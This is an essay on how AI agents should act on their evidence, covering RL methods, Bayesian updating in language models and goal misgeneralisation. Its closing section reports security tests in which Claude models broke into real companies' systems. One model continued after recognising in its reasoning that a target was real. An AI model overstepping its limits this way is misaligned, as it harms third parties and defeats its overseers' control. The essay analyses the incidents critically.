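Baisero and Amato solve this by giving the critic both the history and the state. For a policy that prescribes B, this critic learns a value of 10 when B is the cure and −100 when it isn't. Averaged over the posterior, these give −45, the correct value for the history. The hidden fact reduces noise without changing what the agent learns on average. In their experiments on tasks that required gathering information, this critic led to better policies, faster learning or both. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) shows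 that the state and the policy's own memory are enough for the critic, even if the memory has lost some of the history, because the policy chooses its actions from that memory alone. In a simulated chase, this critic learned faster than one with the full history.

### Rewarding an agent for what its evidence supports

Language-model agents also have to choose between looking further and acting on what they know. They often answer too early, and *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses privileged information to train them not to. In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups, and the agent can lift cups one at a time before it answers. It has found a green cylinder under cup 1 and nothing under cup 3, so the red cylinder is equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4.

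The simulator stores the cylinder's location, but Sin and colleagues don't use that location to score the agent. They use the simulator's rules to calculate the exact posterior from what the agent has seen. A teacher program then looks ahead from this posterior, and the agent's reward for an action is the logarithm of the probability that the teacher would take it. They call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs (RLVB).

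The teacher values an answer at the logarithm of its chance of being right, with a discount of 2% for each extra turn in this task. Guessing between two equally likely cups is worth ln 0.5, or about −0.69, while lifting another cup and then answering is worth ln 0.98, or about −0.02. The teacher's choices are slightly random, but with this gap it guesses only about 0.12% of the time, split equally between the two cups. It therefore answers "cup 4" with a probability of about 0.06%. The agent's reward for that answer is the logarithm of this probability, −7.42, wherever the cylinder is.

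Before each action, the agent also writes a line stating which cups it thinks are still possible. RLVB never scores this line. Sin and colleagues compare the method with a reward for the final answer and with a judge who sees the hidden answer and scores the share of the agent's claims that are true:

| Stated belief | Action | RLVB reward | Judge's score | Outcome reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
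| Cups 2 and 4 | Lift cup 2 | 0 | 1/2 | Comes later |
| All cups | Lift cup 2 | 0 | 1/4 | Comes later |
| Cups 2 and 4 | Answer cup 4 | −7.42 | 1/2 | 1 or 0 |
| Cup 4 | Answer cup 4 | −7.42 | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 |

They trained three vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and tested them on three benchmarks. HiddenGames has seven tasks, including the cups and Minesweeper, and the models had trained on different games of these same tasks. In Pro-Worlds, the agent moves a small window over a large picture and has 35 moves to decide what the picture shows. RoboQuest has robot tasks in simulated kitchens, such as weighing parcels to find the odd one. No model trained on Pro-Worlds or RoboQuest, so these two benchmarks test whether the habit carries over, in RoboQuest's case to tasks too complex for an exact posterior.

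The baselines include GRPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that trains a critic alongside the policy. These are the average percentages of correct answers or completed tasks for the three models:

| Training | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.7 | 17.4 | 34.7 |
| GRPO, outcome reward | 26.8 | 15.1 | 32.0 |
| PPO, outcome reward | 24.4 | 12.9 | 24.2 |
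| PPO, outcome reward and judge | 30.9 | 20.4 | 49.1 |
| RLVB | 38.6 | 30.2 | 59.3 |

RLVB improved on the untrained model in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 17.1 points on average, and beat the judge in eight. It still scored far below the teacher program, which uses the posterior directly and scores 97.5% on HiddenGames and 100% on Pro-Worlds.

The agents improved because they waited for more evidence. Sin and colleagues count the evidence as sufficient when the most likely answer has a posterior probability of at least 95% or, in RoboQuest, when the agent has met all the task's evidence requirements. RLVB agents answered with sufficient evidence in 51% of episodes on HiddenGames, 12% on Pro-Worlds and 74% on RoboQuest, compared with 8%, 0.4% and 36% for the untrained models. With the same amount of evidence, the trained agents were no more accurate than the untrained ones.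 On HiddenGames they were less accurate, which lost them 8.5 points, but waiting for more evidence gained them 26.7.

RLVB mainly made the models act on the beliefs they stated. They did not choose more informative steps or state consistently more accurate beliefs. When the evidence was insufficient and an untrained model had just written that several answers were possible, it still answered on 3% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and benchmark. After RLVB, this fell to between 0.1% and 2.2%. An untrained model that answers "cup 4" after writing "cups 2, 4" acts wrongly even in Parfit's belief-relative sense, because lifting another cup has almost no downside.

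A trained agent can still act wrongly in the evidence-relative sense. In one game, an agent looking for an orange cylinder lifted cups 1 to 4 in turn and found it under cup 4, but misread its colour as yellow and answered cup 5. The answer was right given the agent's belief but wrong given what it had seen, like Bob's meal with the rotten hamburger. The share of episodes with a wrong answer despite sufficient evidence rose from 2–4% to 10–15%, partly because the trained agents reached sufficient evidence much more often.

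### Whether outcome rewards can teach an agent to wait

Sin and colleagues claim that an outcome reward can't teach an agent when to commit, because a lucky guess earns as much as an answer backed by evidence. The rewards are equal in a single episode, but a guess between two cups is right only half the time, so it earns 0.5 on average. Their GRPO and PPO baselines multiplied the reward for a correct answer by 0.999 for each step taken, so waiting reduced the reward very little. An agent that lifts another cup and reads the result correctly therefore earns almost twice as much on average as one that guesses.

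For any history and any answer, if a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward for the answer given the history is the posterior probability that it is correct. The outcome objective is therefore already evidence-relative for an agent that chooses on the basis of its history. It also accounts for the agent's own weaknesses. After RLVB, two of the three models were right in only 56% and 52% of the answers they gave with sufficient evidence in the tabletop tasks, which include the cups. An agent that reads evidence this badly would earn little more on average by lifting another cup before answering than by making a 50-50 guess.

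The results also suggest that the objective didn't cause GRPO's lower accuracy. The penalty for waiting is so small that the expected outcome reward is nearly the same as accuracy, and on HiddenGames RLVB agents were right 38.6% of the time, against 26.8% for GRPO. GRPO therefore failed to find policies that score higher on its own objective.

Noise in the rewards explains some of this failure. GRPO gives every step in an episode the same credit, so when the agent searches carefully but misreads the last cup, it penalizes every lift. But luck alone should average out quickly in a choice as simple as that between two cups. Suppose four of the eight episodes in a group guess, while the other four lift another cup and answer correctly. All four guesses are right in only one group out of 16, so in the other 15 the careful episodes get a higher average reward.

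A larger problem is probably that the model has few careful episodes to learn from. One of the untrained models answered on 87% of the tabletop turns where its evidence was insufficient. If its turns were independent, it would take two steps in a row without answering in about 1.7% of episodes, and about 13% of groups of eight would include such an episode. Even after 50 updates, between 19% and 53% of GRPO's groups had no successful episode, so the model learned nothing from them.

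RLVB overcame this problem partly through features of its training other than the reward. Early in training, the teacher's action replaced the agent's about half the time, and some episodes began with random evidence-gathering steps. The agent therefore practised in well-informed positions that it would rarely have reached by itself. RLVB also compared at least 32 possible turns at each history. To isolate the effect of noise, one could train GRPO with the posterior probability of its final answer as the reward, instead of 1 or 0, and change nothing else. The expected reward would be the same, so any improvement would come from less noisy credit.

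### When the objective is at fault

Sin and colleagues' objection works better against a judge who sees the answer. If cups 2 and 4 are equally likely, the claim "cup 4" scores 1 or 0, for an average of 1/2, and the accurate claim "cups 2, 4" always scores 1/2. The agent gains nothing by being accurate. If cup 4 had a probability of 60%, naming it alone would average 0.6 and naming both cups would still score 0.5. An agent that maximised this score would learn to overstate its confidence, however many episodes it trained on. (The judge in the experiments used a more complicated score, which also checked whether the agent had taken in its latest observation.)

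The problem comes from the scoring rule rather than the judge's knowledge of the truth, since a different rule would reward accuracy. Suppose the agent states a probability for each cup, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. If the posterior is 60% to 40%, stating those probabilities scores −0.67 on average. Stating 90% to 10% scores −0.98, and stating 50% to 50% scores −0.69. Statisticians call a rule like this *proper*, meaning that no report has a higher expected score than the true probabilities.

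RLVB's own reward depends only on the evidence, but it doesn't rank acts by expected return either. Sin and colleagues acknowledge that taking the logarithm of the chance of being right makes the teacher averse to risk. Suppose an agent in Minesweeper can answer now with a 50% chance of being right, or take a step that has a 55% chance of settling the answer but otherwise hits a mine and ends the game. If we ignore any penalty for taking a step, the step has the higher expected outcome reward, 0.55 to 0.5. The teacher values hitting a mine the same as a blind guess, which among ten possible answers is ln 0.1, or −2.30. The step is then worth 0.45 × (−2.30), or about −1.04, while answering now is worth ln 0.5, or about −0.69, so the teacher answers now.

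The reward can also make an agent too reluctant to answer. Answering too early loses several units of reward, but a needless step usually loses only about 0.2. After RLVB, agents ended 19% of HiddenGames episodes without an answer, compared with 7% for the untrained models, and nearly all of these were in Minesweeper. An episode without an answer earns no outcome reward, so a guess on the last turn could only have helped. Someone who prefers no answer to a wrong one can build that preference into the reward. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a correct one, an agent that has run out of moves should guess only when its chance of being right is above one half.

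## The training distribution and the agent's evidence in deployment

Suppose drug B was the cure in 99% of a network's training episodes and drug C in the rest. B's average reward was then 8.9, so the network learned to prescribe it instead of A, which earns 8. Engineers install the network in a hospital whose records show that B cured only half of the last thousand patients who took it. On that evidence, B's expected reward is −45. If the network ignores the records, it will still prescribe B, and the expected reward of each prescription will be 53 points lower than A's.

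The network's estimate of 8.9 was accurate for its training episodes. B came up thousands of times in training, so this isn't extrapolation error. Training may even have led the network to ignore hospital records. If the training records always showed a cure rate of about 99%, they never changed which drug was the best choice, so a network that used them got no higher return than one that didn't.

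If the deployed network receives the records as input, they are part of its evidence, and prescribing B is wrong under expectable consequentialism. If nobody connects the network to the records, its own evidence still favours B, and the people who installed it have ignored the evidence.

### Which distribution "expected" refers to

The training objective averages returns over the training distribution. Averaging over the hospital's patients instead gives a different answer. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*, because an event belongs to many classes and its probability depends on which one we use. A 60-year-old patient who takes drug B belongs to at least three. B might cure 99% of people with this complaint, 50% of the hospital's patients and 80% of its 60-year-old patients.

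The problem most obviously affects people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also affects every rival theory informative enough to guide our decisions. He solves part of the problem by treating all probabilities as conditional. B's chance of working is 99% given the training population and 50% given the hospital's, and the two figures are consistent. But he concedes that this doesn't settle which figure a doctor should act on.

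Under expectable consequentialism, she should condition on all her evidence. She knows which hospital she is in, so she shouldn't use the 99% figure, but she doesn't have to use the narrowest class of patients she can find. If only two 60-year-olds at the hospital have taken B and both recovered, she shouldn't conclude that it cures everyone of that age, because a drug that works half the time cures two patients in a row one time in four.

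*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical methods can keep the reference class problem small across a large group of predictions, although they can't determine the right class for one individual. This helps an engineer who wants good results on average, unless all her data come from hospitals unlike those where the agent will be used.

### Uncertainty left over from training

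Even if the world stays the same, training covers only some of the cases an agent will meet. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) describes a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a new zoo. It can peek through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a picture of the zoo's map. It learns to read the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so training selects map reading. If it then misreads one in five maps of new zoos, map reading works only 80% of the time there, and the robot would have done better to peek.

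The map shows exactly where the otters are, so the robot's input leaves nothing out. But many ways of reading maps fit the training zoos equally well and disagree about new ones, and the robot can't tell which is correct. Ghosh and colleagues treat each possibility as a separate environment M. Given the training data D, each environment has a posterior probability P(M | D). They model deployment as if someone drew an environment from this posterior at the start of each episode and didn't tell the agent which one it was. They call this problem the *epistemic POMDP*, where POMDP stands for partially observable Markov decision process. If the prior is right, a policy's expected return in deployment is

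J(π) = E[J_M(π) | D]

where J_M(π) is its expected return in environment M.

This has the same form as Jackson's drug case. Ghosh and colleagues prove that here, too, the best policy may take an action that, like prescribing drug A, is not the best one in any of the possible environments. They also prove that a policy can be optimal in most of the environments and still do badly. For example, if B is the cure in 98 of 100 equally likely environments, prescribing it is still worse in expectation than prescribing A, because B overtakes A only when its chance of working reaches 98.2%.

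Ordinary training doesn't find such policies because it maximises return in a single environment made up of the training cases. With enough practice, the agent learns what to do in each case, so hedging would not increase its return.

Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated this with a task in which an agent guesses what a picture of clothing shows. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each wrong guess and keeps guessing at the same picture until it is right. They trained a deep Q-network, which learned to give one fixed answer to each picture, so when it was wrong about a new picture, it repeated that answer indefinitely. They compared it with a version that guessed at random after a first mistake, and with one that worked down its list of answers from most to least likely. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but the original network did worst on new ones.

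Suppose the agent's evidence makes "shirt" 90% likely and "coat" 10% likely. Without discounting, these are the average numbers of wrong guesses:

| Strategy | Average wrong guesses |
| --- | --- |
| Always "shirt" | No limit |
| "Shirt" 90% of the time, "coat" 10% | 1 |
| "Shirt" 75% of the time, "coat" 25% | 0.6 |
| "Shirt" first, then "coat" | 0.1 |

The last strategy is the best possible, but it requires the agent to remember its first guess. An agent without memory does best by guessing each answer with a probability proportional to the square root of that answer's posterior probability, which gives 75% and 25% here.

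They also tested a remedy, LEEP, on video games with automatically generated levels. It trains four policies, each on its own random resample of the training levels, and penalises each for departing from a combined policy that gives weight to any action at least one of the four favours. After training on 200 levels, LEEP did clearly better than PPO on new levels in three of the four games and equalled it in the fourth. With only 50 training levels of a maze game, PPO's performance on new mazes fell during training until it was below that of the random policy it had started from. LEEP avoided this decline. Combining the four policies by averaging them worked less well. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that four policies are a crude substitute for a posterior.

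### When the training distribution serves as a prior

An agent with a memory can come much closer to the expectable standard if it trains on many different tasks, a method called *meta-learning*. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why. At the start of each episode, the trainer draws a task θ with probability P(θ) and doesn't reveal it. The network remembers the episode so far, and training adjusts it to do well on average over all the tasks. If its job is to predict the next observation x from the history h, the best it can do is

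P(x | h) = Σ P(θ | h) × P(x | θ, h)

which is the average of the tasks' predictions, weighted by the posterior.

The network can get this result without applying Bayes' rule. Among training episodes that begin with the history h, each task θ occurs with frequency P(θ | h), so a network that fits the data will weight the tasks correctly, with the training distribution serving as the prior and the history as the evidence. Suppose each episode uses a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Among episodes that begin with three heads, the fourth toss is heads 80% of the time, the same figure the doctor in an earlier example calculated after three recoveries.

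Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this on fourteen tasks simple enough to have an exact Bayesian solution. In ten, a network predicted the next observation, and in four, it chose repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs. After training, the networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of the exact solutions.

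Mikulik and colleagues also compared what the two kinds of agent store. For a coin, the Bayesian agent needs only the numbers of heads and tails. The researchers could translate a trained network's internal state into such a tally and still reproduce the network's outputs. Translating the tally into a network's internal state was less reliable, probably because the network also stores irrelevant details, such as the order of the tosses. In the tasks with two options, even untrained networks' internal states were easy to match with the tally, so the resemblance is weaker evidence there. Still, these results suggest that some networks reach something like a reasonable estimate before they act, as reasonable consequentialism requires.

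A network like this could handle the hospital case. Suppose B cures 99% of patients in 99 training hospitals out of 100 and only half in the remaining one, and the network receives the results of B for other doctors' patients at its hospital. Before any results arrive, B has a 98.5% chance of working and a value of 8.36, so the network prescribes it. One death raises the probability that B cures only half of patients at this hospital from 1% to 34%. B's value falls to −9.2, and the network switches to A. After five cures in a row following the death, B's value is 8.02 and the network switches back. If the mix of training hospitals is a reasonable prior, these choices maximise expectable value.

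### When the prior fails

Ortega and colleagues assume that the true task is among those the trainer can sample. If B cured 99% of patients in every training hospital, the posterior would assign zero probability to any other cure rate, however many patients died. A network that matched this posterior exactly would keep prescribing B after a thousand deaths. A real network's behaviour would be hard to predict, because its training included nothing like this.

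Designers also choose training distributions for reasons unrelated to evidence. They may include poisoning in half the training cases so that the network gets enough practice with it, although only 1% of real patients have been poisoned. If a symptom is nine times as common in poisoned patients as in others, the network will learn to assign a 90% probability to poisoning when the symptom is present. The network updates correctly, but its 50% prior is far too high for the real hospital, where the probability of poisoning given the symptom is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.99), or about 8%.

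Even with a good prior, an agent may not learn the optimal policy. Mikulik and colleagues say that their result depends on the network being able to represent that policy and on training reaching it, and that either condition may fail in harder problems.

*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) raises the separate concern that a Bayes-optimal agent acts in an unfamiliar situation as if it knew the probabilities. The paper proposes training methods that make agents behave differently when they recognise that they lack knowledge. Like a penalty for untried actions, such training may be wise if the prior is doubtful.

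### Whether language models update correctly

Tests from 2025 and 2026 give mixed results on whether language models have broad priors and are good at revising them. One might expect both, because the models train on text about almost everything.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measured how closely changes in a model's stated or implied probabilities match those required by Bayes' rule, and found that larger and more capable models were more consistent. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied a similar measure to games with hidden information. The models updated roughly as they should at first, but less and less so as the games went on, which is a serious weakness in an agent that has to act on a long history.

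*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) calculates what GPT-4o and Claude should have concluded from their own stated priors and likelihoods. The paper judges the models' answers accurate, although they differed significantly from the calculated ones. But this test only shows whether a model's beliefs are consistent with each other, so the doctor who was 99% sure of drug B without grounds would pass it.

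A stricter test compares the model's posterior with one that the experimenter has calculated independently. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) used both kinds of test and found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on information in the prompt. However, it concludes that models with suitable tools could already handle complex updates.

A model can also give its prior too little weight, unlike the hospital network, which kept its prior and ignored the records. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a language model that initially assigned a high probability to a hypothesis. After the researchers gave it 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its probability fell to 0.51, about what a neutral prior would have given. An explicit Bayesian calculation that combined the model's original prior with the same evidence gave 0.74.

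Correct beliefs don't guarantee correct predictions either. *BayesBench* (Jiang and Efroni, 2026) gave seven models evidence over several turns of conversation. The larger models were better at inferring hidden quantities, and their updates sometimes matched the Bayesian ones, but they didn't reliably use these inferences to predict outcomes. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, which is small for 2026, so the best current models may do better. Sin and colleagues found a similar gap between belief and action in models that answered before they had enough evidence.

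### Measuring the loss in deployment

Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measure how much an agent loses when deployment differs from training. They call an action *perfectly rational* if it has the highest true value in deployment. The loss from taking action a in state s is

Q†(s, a°) − Q†(s, a)

where Q† is the optimal action value in the deployment environment and a° is the perfectly rational action. They add up the average losses over an episode, do the same for training, and study the difference between the two totals, which they call the *rational risk gap*. It has two parts.

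The *extrinsic* gap comes from differences between the two environments. If values and transitions change smoothly, it is at most

L_s H W(p₀†, p₀) + H² L_s (L_p + 1) W(p†, p)

Here H is the number of steps in an episode, p₀ and p are the probabilities of starting states and of transitions between states in training, and p₀† and p† are the same probabilities in deployment. W is the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. L_s limits how fast values change from state to state, and L_p limits how fast a difference in the transitions spreads. The second term contains the factor H², so doubling the length of an episode quadruples it.

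The hospital example is an easy way to check the limit, because an episode there has one step and no transitions, so only the first term matters. If the states "B cures" and "C cures" are a distance of 1 apart, lowering the probability of "B cures" from 99% to 50% moves 0.49 of the probability over that distance. B's reward differs by 110 between the states, so the limit is 110 × 1 × 0.49 = 53.9, which is exactly how far B's average value fell, from 8.9 to −45.

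The *intrinsic* gap would exist even if the environments were identical, because the agent learns from a limited number of episodes while its policy keeps changing. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

L_Π H √(2 ln |A|) + 2 Σ R_h + 3H² √(ln(4H/δ) / 2T)

The first term reflects the change in the policy during training, where |A| is the number of actions and L_Π limits how strongly a change in the policy affects the states it visits. R_h measures how easily the value functions at step h could fit pure noise, and the sum runs over all steps. T is the number of training episodes. With 100 steps, a million episodes and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 64, while the losses in an episode can add up to at most 5,050 if each reward lies between 0 and 1. More training directly shrinks only this last term and does not reduce a difference between the environments.

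Qian and colleagues tested deep Q-networks on two small problems, the cliff walk and a taxi that picks up and delivers a passenger. During training, the environment replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones, at rates from 0% to 70%, but in deployment it replaced none. The gap grew with the rate of random actions, as the theory suggests. Varying the environment during training reduced it, and so did some techniques that keep the network simple. One of these, a penalty on large weights, reduced the gap from 35 to 15 in the taxi problem and from 207 to 150 on the cliff. Qian and colleagues report full agreement with their hypotheses, but this overstates their results, because the penalty made almost no difference on the cliff at two of the five strengths they tried.

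The cliff example also shows that Qian and colleagues' standard leaves out the agent's evidence. An agent trained with one random action in ten does well to learn the safe route along the top, but it loses 4 points by keeping to that route once the random actions stop in deployment. Qian and colleagues count this as irrational from the first step, when the agent has no evidence yet that anything has changed. Random actions at the training rate would send it in a wrong direction on 7.5% of its steps, so the chance of sixty steps without such a slip would be below 1%. After sixty steps without a slip, an agent with a memory ought to move to the edge, but a network that sees only its current square can't detect that the random actions have stopped.

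They chose an objective standard deliberately, while acknowledging that an agent can be rational relative to its beliefs even when its actions are objectively worse than the alternatives. They argue that training is too large and opaque for anyone to examine what an agent could have known, and that the agent's behaviour matters more directly to the people it affects. These are good reasons for an engineer to measure losses this way, but the standard is too demanding for judging the agent's choices because it makes no allowance for ignorance. If the state includes which drug cures, Jackson's doctor has a loss of 2 whenever she prescribes A. The standard isn't quite actual-consequence consequentialism, though, because it still averages over chance events.

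### Competence with the wrong goal

An agent may also keep its skills in deployment but pursue the wrong goal, a failure called *goal misgeneralisation*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game in which it runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ignored it and ran skilfully to the right-hand end. The agent did this much less often when they moved the coin in a small share of the training levels.

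The hospital network was wrong about how often B worked, whereas this agent's problem concerns what is worth getting. Its training rewards fitted "reach the coin" and "reach the end" equally well, so adopting either goal involved no mistake about the data. In terms of the epistemic POMDP, the possible environments differ in their reward functions. Suppose both goals are equally likely to be right, achieving the right one is worth 10, and a detour to the coin reduces the value by 1. Running straight to the end then has an expected value of 5. If the level continues after the agent touches the coin, taking the detour and then running to the end is worth 9 whichever goal is right. An agent that maximised expectable value would do both, but nothing in training had rewarded this one for allowing that the other goal might be right.

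### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed a case in which its models were wrong about whether their environment was real. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. Each model had to retrieve a secret piece of data from another machine in a fictional scenario. The prompt described everything as a simulation with no internet access, but set no limits on where the model could look. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environments, the machines were in fact connected to the internet.

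The intrusions were wrong judged by their outcomes. In the most serious incident, a model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

The evidence was less clear at first. The testers had told the models that the environment was a simulation, and such tests often include realistic details, so these details were only weak evidence that the company was real. Anthropic calls the models' belief that they were in a simulation "arguably reasonable". But breaking into a real company would do much more harm than succeeding in a simulation would do good. If success in a simulation is worth 1, stopping is worth 0, and breaking into a real company is worth −100, then going ahead has an expected value of (1 − q) − 100q, where q is the probability that the target is real. This value is negative once q exceeds about 1%. A model could therefore be right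 to think that it was probably in a simulation and still be wrong to continue, just as a doctor with one favourable test result should not prescribe B.

As the tests went on, the models saw more signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, encountered the same company in four runs, and each time it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real. In two runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the company had agreed to take part. The model didn't stop in any of the four runs, although by then the evidence was plainly against continuing.

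Mythos 5 recognised early on that its planned action would be a real attack if it was on the real internet, and wrote that this would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. But a model used after its training data end will see a later date whether its surroundings are real or simulated, so the date was hardly evidence. Mythos 5 also failed to recognise the authorities that vouched for the security of its connections, although they were genuine. It never revisited its conclusion, and its action affected 15 real systems. The action may have been permissible in Parfit's belief-relative sense, but not in the evidence-relative one. Anthropic says that the lengths the model went to fell short of ideal behaviour whatever it believed.

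The third model, which Anthropic was using for internal research, also treated real machines as simulated for most of its run. It then noticed that one of them belonged to an account with no connection to the test, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. That was the right response to the new evidence, although Anthropic would have preferred it to stop sooner. Anthropic says newer models may respond better, but cautions that three incidents with different tasks are not a controlled comparison.

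The same standard applies to the people who ran the tests. They believed the machines were offline, which would have made the tests harmless. But like Bob with his hamburger, they could have checked. Anthropic concedes that checking the connections beforehand, or monitoring the logs during the tests, could have exposed the problem.
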